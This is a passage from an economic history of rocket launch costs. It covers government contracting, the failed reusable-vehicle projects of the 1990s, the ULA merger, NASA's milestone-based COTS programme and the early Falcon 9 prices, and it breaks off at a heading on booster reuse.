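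The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 allowed American companies to sell launches themselves. At first they had to compete with NASA, which was selling space on the Shuttle below cost. After the Shuttle stopped launching commercial satellites in 1986, the makers of the Atlas, Delta and Titan rockets began selling launches on them to satellite operators. They improved these old designs step by step instead of replacing them.

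### Who gained from a cheaper launch

Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee. The Air Force paid for part of its launches this way. According to GAO's *The Air Force's Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle Competitive Procurement* (2014), the fee in one version depended on how the actual cost compared with a target. In its simplest form,

$$\text{fee} = f + s\,(C_{\text{target}} - C_{\text{actual}})$$

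where $f$ is the basic fee and $s$ is the supplier's share of any saving. Suppose the target is $100 million, the basic fee is 8 percent of the target, and the supplier keeps a fifth of what it saves. If its engineers find a way to save $10 million a year, the company earns an extra $2 million in the first year. The buyer then sees the lower cost and sets the next target at $90 million, which reduces the basic fee from $8 million to $7.2 million. By the middle of the fourth year the company has lost its whole bonus, and from then on it is worse off for having become more efficient.

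A fixed-price contract helps because the supplier keeps the full $10 million for as long as the price holds. But if the buyer has to go back to the same company for the next contract, the buyer can ask for the company's cost records and bargain the price down to match. Fixed prices reward efficiency for much longer when another company might win the next contract.

The buyers' fear of failure also made cheap rockets harder to sell. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, studied the market for military launches. Its *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006) reported that a government satellite cost about $1 billion and took about five years to build, and that the government bought launches only from companies with a record of success. This made it hard for a new company to win the launches it needed to build such a record.

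The military had no spare satellites waiting, so a failed launch could leave it without one for years. If the only loss were the price of the satellite, this caution would look excessive. One more failure in every hundred launches adds an average loss of $10 million per launch, so a rocket that was $100 million cheaper would be worth using even if ten more launches in every hundred failed.

Governments also kept their own rockets to stay independent. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch two Franco-German communications satellites only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation it dominated. That condition helped persuade European governments to pay for the Ariane rocket, and they divided the contracts roughly in proportion to what each had contributed. Japan, China and India built national launchers too. Each government launched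 its own satellites on its own rocket almost regardless of price, which split a small number of launches among many production lines.

Trade policy kept the cheapest rockets from undercutting the others. In agreements with China in 1989 and Russia in 1993, the United States limited how many commercial satellites those countries could launch and required prices close to Western ones. This partly explains why other suppliers didn't have to match the Soviet Proton's low price in Jones's table.

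The last obstacle was that work was spread across many layers of subcontractors. By 2011 the main American launch company had roughly 3,000 of them. Jones calls a nationwide supplier network a political necessity for a government-funded jobs programme. Each layer adds its own overhead and profit, so if three layers each add 15 percent, the work costs 52 percent more. Bringing the work in-house would save that money, but it would also take jobs from the districts of politicians who voted on the company's budget.

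Monopoly can't explain the first three decades of the stall in launch costs. Jones thinks the fundamental cause of high costs was a lack of competition, and he points to United Launch Alliance (ULA), the monopoly that sold launches to the American military. But ULA dates from 2006, and his own figures show that costs had been flat since 1970. For much of that time, three American manufacturers sold rival rockets, although they depended on the same cautious customer and so may have had little more reason to cut costs than a monopolist.

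### Attempts at a cheaper rocket

In February 1986, a week after the Challenger accident, President Reagan announced the National Aero-Space Plane, which would take off from a runway and fly into orbit. A rocket that burns hydrogen carries about six kilograms of oxygen for every kilogram of fuel. To avoid carrying most of that oxygen, the plane would use scramjets, engines that burn fuel in air flowing through them at supersonic speed. No scramjet had ever flown, and wind tunnels could properly test one only up to about a third of orbital speed, so the designers relied on computer simulations for the rest. Their estimates of weight and cost kept growing. The government ended the program in the mid-1990s after spending roughly $1.7 billion without building the aircraft.

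The idea was an odd way to save money. Liquid oxygen is cheap, and to avoid carrying it, the plane had to stay in the atmosphere at speeds where the air would severely heat its skin and engines.

The DC-X was much more modest. The Pentagon's missile-defence office paid McDonnell Douglas about $60 million for a small rocket that would take off and land vertically, using existing engines and a very small ground crew. On its first flight, in August 1993, it rose to about 46 metres, moved sideways and landed on its legs. It made twelve flights, two of them only 26 hours apart, but never climbed above about 3 km or came anywhere near orbital speed. In July 1996 a landing leg failed to extend because a technician had left a line disconnected, and the rocket fell over and burned. NASA, which had taken over the project, did not replace it.

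The DC-X showed that a rocket could land on its engines and fly again the next day. Its designers next wanted to build a vehicle that would reach orbit in a single stage and return whole, which is much harder. Even with hydrogen as the fuel, the rocket equation leaves about 12 percent of the liftoff mass for the tanks, engines, heat shield, landing gear and payload. If the structure takes up 10 percent, 2 percent is left for payload, and an increase in the structure to 11 percent would cut the payload in half.

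NASA pursued that goal with another vehicle. According to GAO, it signed an agreement with Lockheed Martin in July 1996 to build the X-33, an uncrewed test vehicle. The X-33 was a half-scale prototype for VentureStar, which Lockheed Martin hoped would replace the Shuttle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitches Slow Rocket Plane Development*. NASA wanted to cut the cost of reaching orbit by a factor of ten, to about $1,000 a pound. GAO reports that the X-33 was supposed to demonstrate lightweight fuel tanks, advanced engines, a durable heat shield, and quick, cheap turnaround between flights.

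The hydrogen tanks were made of graphite composite to save weight. By August 1999, parts for each of the main new technologies had come apart during assembly, according to the Los Angeles Times. The planned first flight slipped 16 months to July 2000, and GAO found that NASA had also lowered the planned test speed. In late 1999 a fuel tank failed on a test stand. NASA refused to provide more money in March 2001, and the $1.3 billion programme ended without a flight, SpaceNews reported. Lockheed Martin abandoned VentureStar. GAO's *NASA Project Management* credits the agreement with limiting NASA's exposure to cost growth. But the agreement did not solve the tank's technical problems, and it gave Lockheed Martin little reason to keep paying once the commercial case had weakened.

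Supporters of the DC-X blamed NASA's choice of Lockheed Martin in 1996. McDonnell Douglas had offered a larger vehicle of the same kind as the DC-X, and Rockwell a winged one closer to the Shuttle. Critics argued that NASA rewarded Lockheed Martin for proposing the most new technology, when a project meant to lower costs should have used as little as possible. If the tanks, engine and heat shield each had an independent 80 percent chance of working, the chance that all three would work would be about 51 percent.

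NASA could answer that experimental vehicles are meant to test technologies that companies won't risk on their own. That is a fair defence of testing composite tanks, but a weaker one of making the whole programme depend on them. McDonnell Douglas's design might also have failed, since it faced the same 12 percent limit. After the X-33, NASA turned to what SpaceNews called less revolutionary approaches, including vehicles that drop stages on the way up.

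Private companies tried too, encouraged by plans in the 1990s for networks of dozens or hundreds of communications satellites. Kistler Aerospace, founded in 1993, designed a two-stage rocket called the K-1, with both stages meant to land using parachutes and airbags. To save on development, it bought engines left over from the Soviet Moon programme. Kistler raised and borrowed more than $500 million and built much of its first vehicle. Then Iridium, the first of the big satellite networks, went bankrupt in 1999, and investors lost interest in the others. Kistler filed for bankruptcy in 2003 without launching anything.

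The Texas banker Andrew Beal founded Beal Aerospace in 1997 and funded it himself. Its BA-2 was to be a large expendable rocket, kept simple by using pressurised tanks instead of pumps to push hydrogen peroxide and kerosene into its engines. The company test-fired a very large engine in March 2000 but closed that October, after Beal had reportedly spent about $200 million. He said no private company could compete with rockets that NASA subsidised, referring to the same $4.5 billion Space Launch Initiative under which NASA later declined to fund the X-33. His complaint was reasonable, but the satellite market had also collapsed by then and the BA-2 was still far from flying, so subsidies may not have been decisive.

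The five projects failed for different reasons. Technical problems stopped the space plane and the X-33, Kistler ran out of money, and Beal chose to stop funding his rocket. The DC-X worked until it was lost because someone forgot to connect a line. None of the five tried the smaller step of landing only the booster of an otherwise ordinary two-stage rocket.

### Two rockets for one customer

The Air Force tried a more conventional approach with the Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle (EELV) programme, which began in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Space Launch* traces the programme to years of worry about rising costs and falling reliability. It aimed to cut the recurring cost of a launch by at least 25 to 50 percent without reducing reliability, according to GAO's *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle*.

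GAO's *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* (2011), a later report with the same title, describes how the plan went wrong. The Pentagon hired four companies to draw up designs, intending to pick one. In 1997 it decided to keep two, because forecasters expected enough commercial launches to support both, and competition would lower the government's price. In 1998 it gave fixed-price contracts to Boeing for the Delta IV and Lockheed Martin for the Atlas V. It treated launches as a commercial product, so it did not ask for detailed cost records.

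Boeing built a factory in Decatur, Alabama, that could make 40 booster cores a year. A core is the main body of the rocket, and most versions use one. In 1998 Boeing ordered engines, guidance systems and other hardware for 42 cores, which planners expected to use within a few years. By 2000 forecasters had sharply cut their estimates of commercial demand. The programme was still using up that hardware in 2011.

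EELV's early years suggest that cost-plus contracts alone don't explain the stall. The Air Force had fixed prices, two competing companies and few paperwork requirements, but the prices it expected to pay still rose when the other customers failed to appear. Both companies had designed their factories for a flight rate they never reached, much as NASA had with the Shuttle.

In 2005 the Pentagon changed the contracts to keep both suppliers in business. It began paying each company's fixed costs, including launch pads, engineers and other staff, under a cost-plus contract for "launch capability". It bought the rockets under a separate fixed-price contract. Officials wanted to avoid extra charges every time a late satellite delayed a launch, so they paid for what GAO calls a standing army of personnel, whether or not there was a launch.

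### The merger

In May 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin announced that they would combine their government launch businesses into ULA. The FTC's staff thought the merger was probably illegal unless some other public interest outweighed the harm. Moiseyev (2006), in *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation*, wrote to the Pentagon that the merger would create a monopoly, raise prices and reduce innovation. The two companies were due to receive nearly $550 million a year in infrastructure subsidies and claimed that merging would save about $150 million of that. Moiseyev doubted that the government would see much of the saving once the companies no longer had to compete.

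The Department of Defense (2006) agreed that the savings were too small to justify losing competition, and acknowledged that on the most negative view prices would rise in the long run. It supported the merger anyway because it expected ULA to be more reliable. National policy required two families of rockets, so that a failure of one would not stop all military launches. After past failures, suppliers had taken three to 23 months to fly again. But with so few launches to share, each company's team got too little practice, whereas a single workforce could build and launch both families. The department said that the older Delta II and Atlas II had failed less often when they launched more often, and that the new rockets were flying so seldom that the risk was unacceptable.

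The FTC approved the merger in October 2006 with conditions. ULA had to treat all satellite makers equally, its parent companies had to give rival launchers fair consideration, and all three had to protect competitors' confidential information. The conditions did not restore competition between the Atlas and the Delta. In the FTC's *Concurring Statement* (2007), Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour wrote that on competition grounds alone she would have had to vote to challenge the deal. *Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic* (2007), joined by two colleagues, argued that dividing so few launches between two companies would leave each with too little experience to stay proficient.

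SpaceX, which had not yet reached orbit, objected in *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006) and wanted ULA to give up some or all of its subsidies. The FTC (2007) replied that this was unlikely to make up for the lost competition between Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

After the merger, ULA had to keep making both rockets, whereas a monopolist can normally close its weaker product line. The government therefore gave up competition but still paid for two designs, with separate launch pads for each.

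### Readiness and rockets

GAO's 2014 report gives the programme's funding and number of launches for each year. These figures, grouped into two periods, show what the Air Force spent after the merger.

| Years | EELV funding | Launches | Funding per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | $5.6 billion | 15 | $376 million |
| 2010–2013 | $9.1 billion | 36 | $254 million |
| 2006–2013 | $14.8 billion | 51 | $290 million |

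These averages are rough because the Air Force ordered rockets years before they flew, and some of the spending was for launches after 2013. The drop between the two periods therefore does not mean that rockets became cheaper. The Atlas V could lift about 10 to 19 tonnes to LEO, depending on the version. At $290 million a launch, that is roughly $15,000 to $30,000 per kilogram, about the same price as on American rockets of the previous decades.

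Part of the $290 million paid for readiness, and most of the rest paid for rockets. Musk (2014), in *Testimony of Elon Musk, Hearing on National Security Space Launch Programs*, put the readiness payments at an average of $1.2 billion a year. ULA received this money whether it launched eight rockets or none. With eight launches in a year, readiness cost $150 million per launch, about half the average in the table. With four, it would have cost $300 million per launch, not counting the rockets.

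Musk was a competitor trying to win ULA's business, but GAO agrees with him about how the arrangement worked. If his figure is right, readiness payments had more than doubled from the $550 million that Moiseyev reported before the merger. The comparison is inexact because the later contracts also covered propellants, transport and the work of fitting satellites to rockets.

Because the contracts did not separate these costs by launch, the Pentagon could not tell what each launch cost. It also had trouble getting reimbursed for its support when ULA sold launches to other customers. Until December 2013, ULA refunded only a small amount for each of those launches, based on about 30 days' use of a launch pad. Other buyers could therefore get a price close to the marginal cost, while the Air Force paid most of the fixed costs.

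ULA had little reason to make any of this cheaper. In 2011, GAO found that every government audit of EELV pricing since ULA's formation had ended in an adverse opinion, with 20 to 60 percent of costs unsupported or in question. Reviewers in one case expected the price of the Delta IV's main engine to quadruple but could not find out why. To judge whether suppliers needed steadier orders, the Pentagon relied on a survey that ULA had run. A ULA official told GAO that the company "wanted certain answers." It had suggested to its suppliers which risks they might list, then presented the same risks to the Pentagon as the suppliers' main concerns.

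In 2011 the Pentagon planned to spend about $15 billion on 40 cores over five years, or $375 million each. It then collected better data on ULA's costs, and in December 2013 it agreed to buy 35 cores, claiming a saving of $4.4 billion against its earlier budget. Musk called the saving an illusion because the budget was based on worst-case assumptions. GAO thought the better data had helped and the prospect of a competitor probably had too.

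### The case for paying more

ULA delivered the reliability it had promised. GAO counted 67 successful Atlas V and Delta IV launches in a row from 2002 to early 2014. By contrast, three Titan IV launches in a row failed in 1998 and 1999, costing the government well over a billion dollars in satellites. Kovacic concludes in *Competition Policy Retrospective* that ULA met the goals that had justified the merger.

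It is harder to say how much the merger contributed to that record. About fifteen of the 67 launches took place before ULA existed, when two separate teams did the work. The count is also slightly generous because it includes the first heavy Delta IV, a 2004 test flight that shut down its engines early and missed its planned orbit. Even 67 straight successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4 percent, so the record cannot show whether two companies would have done noticeably worse. GAO also reports that the Pentagon, in its own studies, credited the successes to extra checks before each launch, which began after the failures of the 1990s and did not depend on a monopoly.

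A more general defence of the industry is that a cheaper rocket would not have paid for itself. Suppose a satellite costs $1 billion and its launch costs $150 million. Halving the launch price makes the whole mission only 6.5 percent cheaper. Even if the customer responds by flying 7 percent more missions, the supplier's revenue falls by nearly half. Economists call such demand inelastic, meaning that the number of sales hardly responds to the price. In general,

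$$\varepsilon_{\text{launch}} \approx s \times \varepsilon_{\text{mission}}$$

where $s$ is the launch's share of the mission's cost and each $\varepsilon$ is the percentage rise in demand when a price falls by 1 percent. A price cut raises revenue only if $\varepsilon_{\text{launch}}$ is greater than 1. If launch is 13 percent of the cost, demand for missions would have to be nearly eight times as responsive as that.

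Commercial satellites were cheaper, so launch was a larger share of their cost, but their numbers were limited too. Jones estimates the commercial market at roughly 25 to 35 launches a year before the Falcon 9. The main customers needed positions in geostationary orbit, which are scarce and allocated internationally. Beal and Kistler had both counted on new kinds of satellites to get around that limit. Guenther (2025) favours more competition in the think-tank paper *Reigniting Rocket Competition*, but concedes that government business alone cannot support several launch companies.

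Inelastic demand explains why an established supplier would not cut its prices, but it does less to explain why nobody cut costs. A supplier that halves its costs and keeps its price the same makes more money even without selling more launches. The FTC put the cost of developing a new rocket at more than $1 billion. If one had cost $1.5 billion and saved $100 million on each of eight military launches a year, it would have repaid the investment in under two years of flying. Nobody in 2006 could be sure that such savings were possible, but the market was large enough to repay the investment if they were. However, ULA could expect the Air Force to negotiate much of the saving away, while a newcomer had to spend the money first and build a record of successful flights before the Air Force would buy from it.

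## Fixed-price contracts and the first Falcon 9, 2002 to 2015

A different government customer, NASA, helped SpaceX get past this obstacle. In August 2006 it agreed to pay the company up to $278 million to develop a new rocket and cargo capsule, although SpaceX's only launch so far had ended in a fire.

### Private money and the Falcon 1

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and put in about $100 million of his own money from the sale of the online payments company PayPal. The company's first rocket, the Falcon 1, was 21 metres tall and could lift only a few hundred kilograms. A single kerosene engine, the Merlin, powered its first stage. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the first two launches.

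The first three launches of Falcon 1, SpaceX's first rocket, failed. In March 2006 a fuel leak caught fire and the engine shut down about half a minute after liftoff. A year later the rocket reached space, but propellant sloshing in the upper stage's tank made it lose control. In August 2008 leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the upper stage just after they separated. SpaceX's engineers only had to add a slightly longer delay before separation to fix this. They launched again eight weeks later, on 28 September 2008, and reached orbit. Musk has since said that another failure would have finished the company.

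SpaceX could survive three failed launches because each one was cheap. It spent only about $90 million developing the Falcon 1, and the payloads were small. The Air Force could not let a supplier learn from failed launches because its satellites cost $1 billion each.

In December 2008 NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights to the space station, although the Falcon 9 had not yet flown. *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk* (2011) puts the company's total spending from 2002 to 2010 at less than $800 million, including its factory, three launch sites and seven launches. The contract was worth more than twice that amount, and it made NASA the company's anchor customer, a buyer whose large, early commitment lets a supplier finance a new product.

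Musk also said SpaceX had made a profit every year since 2007. This is weak evidence about what a Falcon 9 cost to build and launch, because a company can report profits on development payments before its main rocket has flown.

### How NASA paid for results

The $278 million came from Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), a programme that NASA set up in 2005 to find companies that could supply the space station after the Shuttle retired. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, gave the programme a fixed budget of $500 million. He had run In-Q-Tel, a fund that invests in technology companies for the CIA, and he wanted NASA to behave like an investor.

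According to NASA's official history of the programme, *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA and each company agreed on milestones and set a price for each one. These included raising a certain amount of private money, passing a design review and completing a test flight. NASA paid only after the company reached a milestone, and the company covered any cost overruns. NASA aimed to pay within three days, compared with up to 30 under a normal contract. The company kept its designs and could sell the rocket to anyone.

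NASA also specified much less than usual. It set a target for the cargo a company should be able to deliver each year, but let the company choose the size of the vehicle, the number of flights and the launch site. The station's rules for visiting spacecraft contained thousands of requirements, which NASA staff condensed into a document of about 130 pages. NASA still checked the work closely. Before a big design review, its specialists might raise as many as 600 points, which the programme's managers sorted and merged so the company had to answer only the relevant ones.

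Twenty companies submitted proposals. A venture capitalist who advised NASA argued that a company's ability to raise money mattered more than its technical skill. NASA chose SpaceX first, then picked Rocketplane Kistler, which had weak finances, over a company with a riskier design. Rocketplane Kistler had taken over Kistler's unfinished K-1 rocket. As a precaution, NASA put financial milestones early in the agreement. Rocketplane Kistler missed them, and NASA ended the agreement in October 2007 after paying $32.1 million. It held a second competition and gave the remaining $170 million to Orbital Sciences, whose Cygnus spacecraft reached the station in September 2013.

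Rocketplane Kistler's failure shows that milestone payments do not guarantee a working rocket, but the payments limited NASA's loss to a small fraction of the $1.3 billion that had gone into the X-33. Unlike the X-33 agreement, COTS had a second supplier, which kept the programme going, and it let the companies use technology they already understood. A customer was also waiting for the cargo flights.

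The price was not entirely fixed, however. By the time SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the station in May 2012, NASA had agreed to pay $396 million, 42 percent more than the original sum. The original agreement had scheduled the last demonstration flight for 2009. Hackler says most of the added milestones were for extra hardware and engine tests to reduce risk, so NASA was buying additional work instead of reimbursing overruns, though SpaceX might have had to do some of those tests anyway. Zapata reports in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* that SpaceX invested $454 million alongside NASA's money.

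### What the Falcon 9 would have cost NASA

The best-known evidence that SpaceX developed the Falcon 9 cheaply comes from NAFCOM, a NASA cost model. It uses records of past NASA and Air Force projects to predict a new vehicle's cost from its weight, its technology and the way its developers work. Jones reports that it predicted a development cost of $1,383 million for the Falcon 9 under traditional contracting, compared with an estimated $443 million for SpaceX, or 68 percent less.

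Other writers quote $4 billion or $1.7 billion for the traditional approach. NASA's August 2011 presentation, *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates*, contains all of these figures because the agency's analysts ran the NAFCOM cost model twice.

| Run of the model | Assumed approach | Test rockets included | Estimate, 2010 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, late 2010 | Cost-plus, NASA's usual culture | 1 | $3,977 million |
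| First, late 2010 | Cost-plus, more commercial culture | 1 | $1,659 million |
| Revised, 2011 | Cost-plus | 2 | $1,383 million |
| Revised, 2011 | Fixed price | 2 | $443 million |

The presentation's summary gives the second figure as $1,695 million, but the detailed table adds up to $1,659 million, so someone probably swapped two digits.

Between the two runs, NASA staff visited SpaceX and corrected the inputs. They learned that the Falcon 9 reused more of the Falcon 1 and used more off-the-shelf parts than they had assumed. They also found that they had counted some of the structure's weight as electronics, which usually cost far more per kilogram. The highest estimate for a cost-plus contract fell by $2.6 billion, even though the revised run included an extra test rocket. When Zapata suggested in 2017 that SpaceX might have been ten times cheaper, he used the $4 billion estimate, which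 NASA had already replaced.

The revised comparison has problems too. Both of its figures are estimates from the model, and $443 million is not what SpaceX spent. The cost-plus estimate also includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and contingency (a reserve for unexpected problems), while the fixed-price estimate includes nothing for them. This difference accounts for just over half of the gap. Without those items, the estimates are $900 million and $443 million, so the cost-plus estimate is about twice the fixed-price one instead of three times.

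The rest of the gap comes from settings the analysts chose. They entered an "efficient" team, lean management, stable requirements and no government oversight for the fixed-price case, and the opposites for the cost-plus case. The model can estimate how much an efficient team would save, but it cannot show that SpaceX had one or that a fixed-price contract creates one.

The model also lacked data on companies like SpaceX. McAfee, Culver and Naderi (2011), in *NASA Air Force Cost Model (NAFCOM)*, note that none of the 149 missions in its database was a commercial project. They report that the fixed-price estimate came within 13 percent of the cost under SpaceX's agreement with NASA. But SpaceX had already published its costs when the analysts revised their inputs, so the close match isn't good evidence that the model could predict them.

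SpaceX's actual spending is better evidence. According to a 2010 NASA report quoted by Zapata, SpaceX spent about $300 million on the Falcon 9 and $90 million on the Falcon 1, and part of the Falcon 1 spending helped the larger rocket. NASA said it had verified both figures. The total of $390 million is well under half of the $1 billion or more that the FTC gave in 2006 as the cost of developing a new rocket. But the total leaves out later upgrades that made the Falcon 9 much more capable, and the first version was smaller than most versions of the Atlas V. SpaceX probably developed its rocket for a half or a third of what an established contractor would have spent, rather than a tenth.

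### Why the first Falcon 9 was cheap to build

The Falcon 9 used nine Merlin engines on its first stage and one on its second, with a larger nozzle for use in a vacuum. Both stages burned kerosene and had tanks of the same diameter, so SpaceX could build them with much of the same tooling. The Atlas V had a Russian kerosene engine on its first stage and an American hydrogen engine on its second, each with its own factory, specialists and ground equipment.

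Because each rocket used ten engines, SpaceX was also building them in quantity long before it launched often. Suppose an engine gets 15 percent cheaper each time total output doubles. After ten flights, a company that used one engine per rocket would have built ten, and the tenth would cost 58 percent as much as the first. SpaceX would have built a hundred, and the hundredth would cost 34 percent as much as the first.

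SpaceX gave up some performance for this simplicity. Using kerosene in the upper stage reduced the payload a rocket of a given size could carry, and the first Falcon 9 delivered a smaller share of its liftoff mass to orbit than the Saturn V had. But propellant is cheap and extra tank length costs fairly little, so a larger rocket with simpler parts can still cost less per kilogram of payload. Wertz and Larson had recommended this approach in 1996.

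Having nine engines also makes it more likely that one will fail, so the designers made the rocket able to keep flying after losing one or even two. In October 2012 an engine failed on the first cargo flight under the $1.6 billion contract. The other eight burned for longer and Dragon reached the station, but the rocket left a small commercial satellite in too low an orbit, and the satellite soon burned up. Musk told the Senate in 2014 that SpaceX had achieved "100% mission success", despite the loss of this satellite.

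SpaceX made most of the rocket itself, in a single factory near Los Angeles. Designers could walk over to the people building their parts and change a drawing the same day. When a supplier's price was too high, SpaceX often made the part in-house or adapted an ordinary product. Hackler mentions lockers in Dragon that used a modified latch from a bathroom stall. The company tested every Merlin engine at a site in Texas that it had taken over from Beal Aerospace.

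According to NASA, SpaceX estimated that every dollar of work it sent to a subcontractor cost between $3 and $5 because of the subcontractor's overhead and profit. NASA repeated this figure without checking it. Overhead and profit alone can hardly explain so large an increase, since it would take eight layers of subcontractors, each adding 15 percent, to triple the price. The rest could come from suppliers who made a few parts a year for customers who did not care much about the price. The estimate probably doesn't apply to every part of a rocket, because SpaceX had the most reason to take over work where suppliers charged too much.

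The company's small size probably mattered at least as much. Hackler reports that SpaceX had fewer than 100 employees when it won the COTS agreement, and that engineers needed approval from few managers to make a decision. Musk was both chief executive and chief engineer, so he could trade performance against cost without a negotiation between departments. Jones adds that the staff were young graduates who worked a lot of unpaid overtime. Unpaid overtime makes a rocket cheaper for the company but doesn't reduce the work needed to build it.

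SpaceX also benefited from research that doesn't appear in its accounts. NASA's Ames Research Center had invented the material for Dragon's heat shield in the 1990s and helped SpaceX develop its own version. NASA engineers with years of experience on the Shuttle and the station advised the company throughout. According to Hackler, SpaceX's staff took a while to accept that they needed the help.

As a result, SpaceX had very low fixed costs. By Musk's figures, it spent less in total from 2002 to 2010 than the $1.2 billion ULA received in a single year for staying ready to launch.

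### The price before any booster had landed

The Falcon 9 first flew in June 2010. SpaceX priced the first version at about $6,000 per kilogram in 2018 dollars. In September 2013 it introduced a longer version with more powerful engines, and soon advertised it at $61.2 million for 13,150 kg. The table compares these prices with the median price of the systems in Jones's data that first flew between 1970 and 2000, and with the 2026 price for a heavy load on a rocket that recovers its booster.

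| | 2018 dollars per kg to LEO | Share of the total fall so far |
|---|---|---|
| Median system, 1970–2000 | $16,000 | – |
| First Falcon 9, 2013 missions | $6,000 | 78% |
| Upgraded Falcon 9, 2014 | $4,900 | 87% |
| Falcon 9 with booster recovery, 2026 | $3,200 | 100% |

In dollar terms, nearly nine tenths of the fall in list price came before the first booster landing in December 2015. The price fell by a factor of 3.3 before the landing and 1.5 afterwards. Reuse cannot have directly caused the earlier drop, because SpaceX was still throwing away every rocket. Frequent launches do not explain it either, because the landing came on only the 20th Falcon 9 flight, and the rocket had averaged fewer than four flights a year.

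The size of the fall depends on the baseline, though. Jones puts the Soviet Proton at $4,100 per kilogram, so a customer who could buy a Proton launch at that price would have seen no fall by 2015.

These figures are also prices, and SpaceX may have set them below its costs. NASA's fixed-price estimate puts the two test rockets at $144 million, or $72 million each, well above the $54 million that SpaceX was charging. The first few rockets of any design cost more than later ones, so SpaceX did not necessarily lose money on the average flight. But it could easily have lost money on the early flights while it waited for costs to fall.

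NASA may also have helped keep prices low for SpaceX's other customers. Musk put the average cargo mission at about $115 million in 2011 dollars, which leaves $61 million for the capsule and its operations if the rocket cost $54 million. Zapata notes that NASA pays more than a private customer for a Falcon 9 launch. If the cargo flights covered a large share of the factory and staff costs, SpaceX could sell other launches for little more than the cost of an additional rocket. ULA had a similar advantage when it sold Atlas launches to other customers while the Air Force paid most of its fixed costs. SpaceX, however, had won its cargo contract in a competition, at a fixed price.

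### Did cargo to the space station get cheaper?

NASA also had to pay for the Dragon capsule, so a cheaper rocket did not necessarily make cargo delivery cheaper. Some official figures supported Ravi Margasahayam, the NASA engineer who thought the Shuttle had been cheaper.

According to Jones, NASA told Congress in 2011 that commercial deliveries would cost an estimated $26,770 a pound, while the House paper put the Shuttle at $21,268 a pound. Jones's own recalculation found commercial deliveries cheaper. Zapata tried to resolve the disagreement by using the cargo that Dragon had actually delivered by June 2017, including the cost of a flight that exploded in June 2015 and delivered nothing. He compared the result with a scenario in which the Shuttle had kept flying twice a year to carry the same cargo as SpaceX and Orbital.

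| Calculation | Commercial, per kg | Shuttle, per kg | Shuttle's cost relative to commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's estimates for Congress, 2011 | $59,000 | $46,900 | 0.8 |
| Jones, full capacity | $25,000 | $105,800 | 4.2 |
| Jones's costs with Zapata's average loads | $79,400 | $122,600 | 1.5 |
| Zapata, SpaceX's actual deliveries | $89,000 | $272,000 | 3.1 |
| Zapata, both vehicles full | $51,000 | $170,000 | 3.3 |
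| Zapata, five Shuttle flights a year | $89,000 | $96,000 | 1.1 |

The rows use dollars of different years, so only the ratios are comparable.

Jones's factor of four overstates SpaceX's cost advantage. He assumed that Dragon could carry 6,000 kg, but Zapata gives its capacity as 3,310 kg, and its average delivery was 1,889 kg. The Shuttle delivered an average of 13,841 kg when it carried a cargo module. The third row combines these average loads with Jones's costs and shows that the Shuttle cost only about 1.5 times as much per kilogram as SpaceX.

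The other ratios depend mainly on how often the Shuttle would have flown. With five flights a year, its cost per kilogram would have almost matched SpaceX's and been lower than the $135,000 that Zapata calculated for Orbital. But those flights would have delivered about 69 tonnes a year, while NASA had ordered 40 tonnes in total from its two suppliers over several years, so it would have had no use for most of that capacity. For the amount NASA needed, Zapata's factor of three is the best of these estimates.

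Even that is somewhat unfair to the Shuttle, because both men treat it as only a cargo ship when they compare it with SpaceX. It also carried crews, and after 2011 NASA had to buy seats for its astronauts on Russian rockets. Cargo deliveries got cheaper, but by much less than the rocket did.

### The lawsuit and military launches

By early 2014 SpaceX had launched eight Falcon 9s but had not won a contract to launch a large military satellite. In 2012 the Pentagon had ordered that new companies be allowed to compete for up to 14 launches. But in December 2013 the Air Force made its large multi-year purchase from ULA without inviting other offers. Musk told the Senate in March 2014 that the Air Force might also postpone many of the 14 launches while leaving ULA's order untouched. He said a military launch on a Falcon 9 would cost well under $100 million, compared with about $380 million for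 ULA.

Before it could launch a military satellite, SpaceX had to complete three successful flights of the upgraded Falcon 9, two of them in a row, and pass many engineering reviews and audits. It had completed the flights by January 2014. Musk complained that the Atlas V and Delta IV had won their first military orders in 1998 under less demanding requirements. He had a point, since neither rocket had flown by then, but the Air Force could reply that it had become more careful after the Titan IV failures of 1998 and 1999.

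In April 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force in the US Court of Federal Claims to open the purchase to competition. It had successfully challenged a government award once before, in 2004, when its protest to GAO led NASA to withdraw a $227 million contract given to Kistler without competition. SpaceX and the Air Force settled in January 2015. SpaceX dropped the suit, the Air Force promised to open more launches to competition, and ULA kept its order. The Air Force certified the Falcon 9 that May.

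SpaceX then won contracts to launch two GPS navigation satellites for $83 million and $96.5 million, both under $100 million as Musk had promised. These prices were 34% and 56% above the commercial list price of $62 million, which gives a rough idea of what the military's extra requirements cost even with a competitive supplier.

The Air Force's savings are less clear. *Is SpaceX Undercutting the Competition Even More Than Anyone Thought?* (Morris 2017) cites an Air Force budget estimate of $422 million for a ULA launch in 2020, about five times SpaceX's lower price. That estimate covers both the Atlas V and the much larger and more expensive Delta IV Heavy, which a GPS satellite does not need. ULA's chief executive, Tory Bruno, called the comparison misleading and put the full government cost of an Atlas V launch at $164 million, which is 1.7 to 2 times what SpaceX charged.

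ULA cut the price of the Atlas V by about a third in April 2017 and said it would eliminate nearly a quarter of its jobs by the end of the year. The rocket was the same, so ULA could have cut much of the old price earlier.

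## Booster landing and reuse, 2013 to 2026

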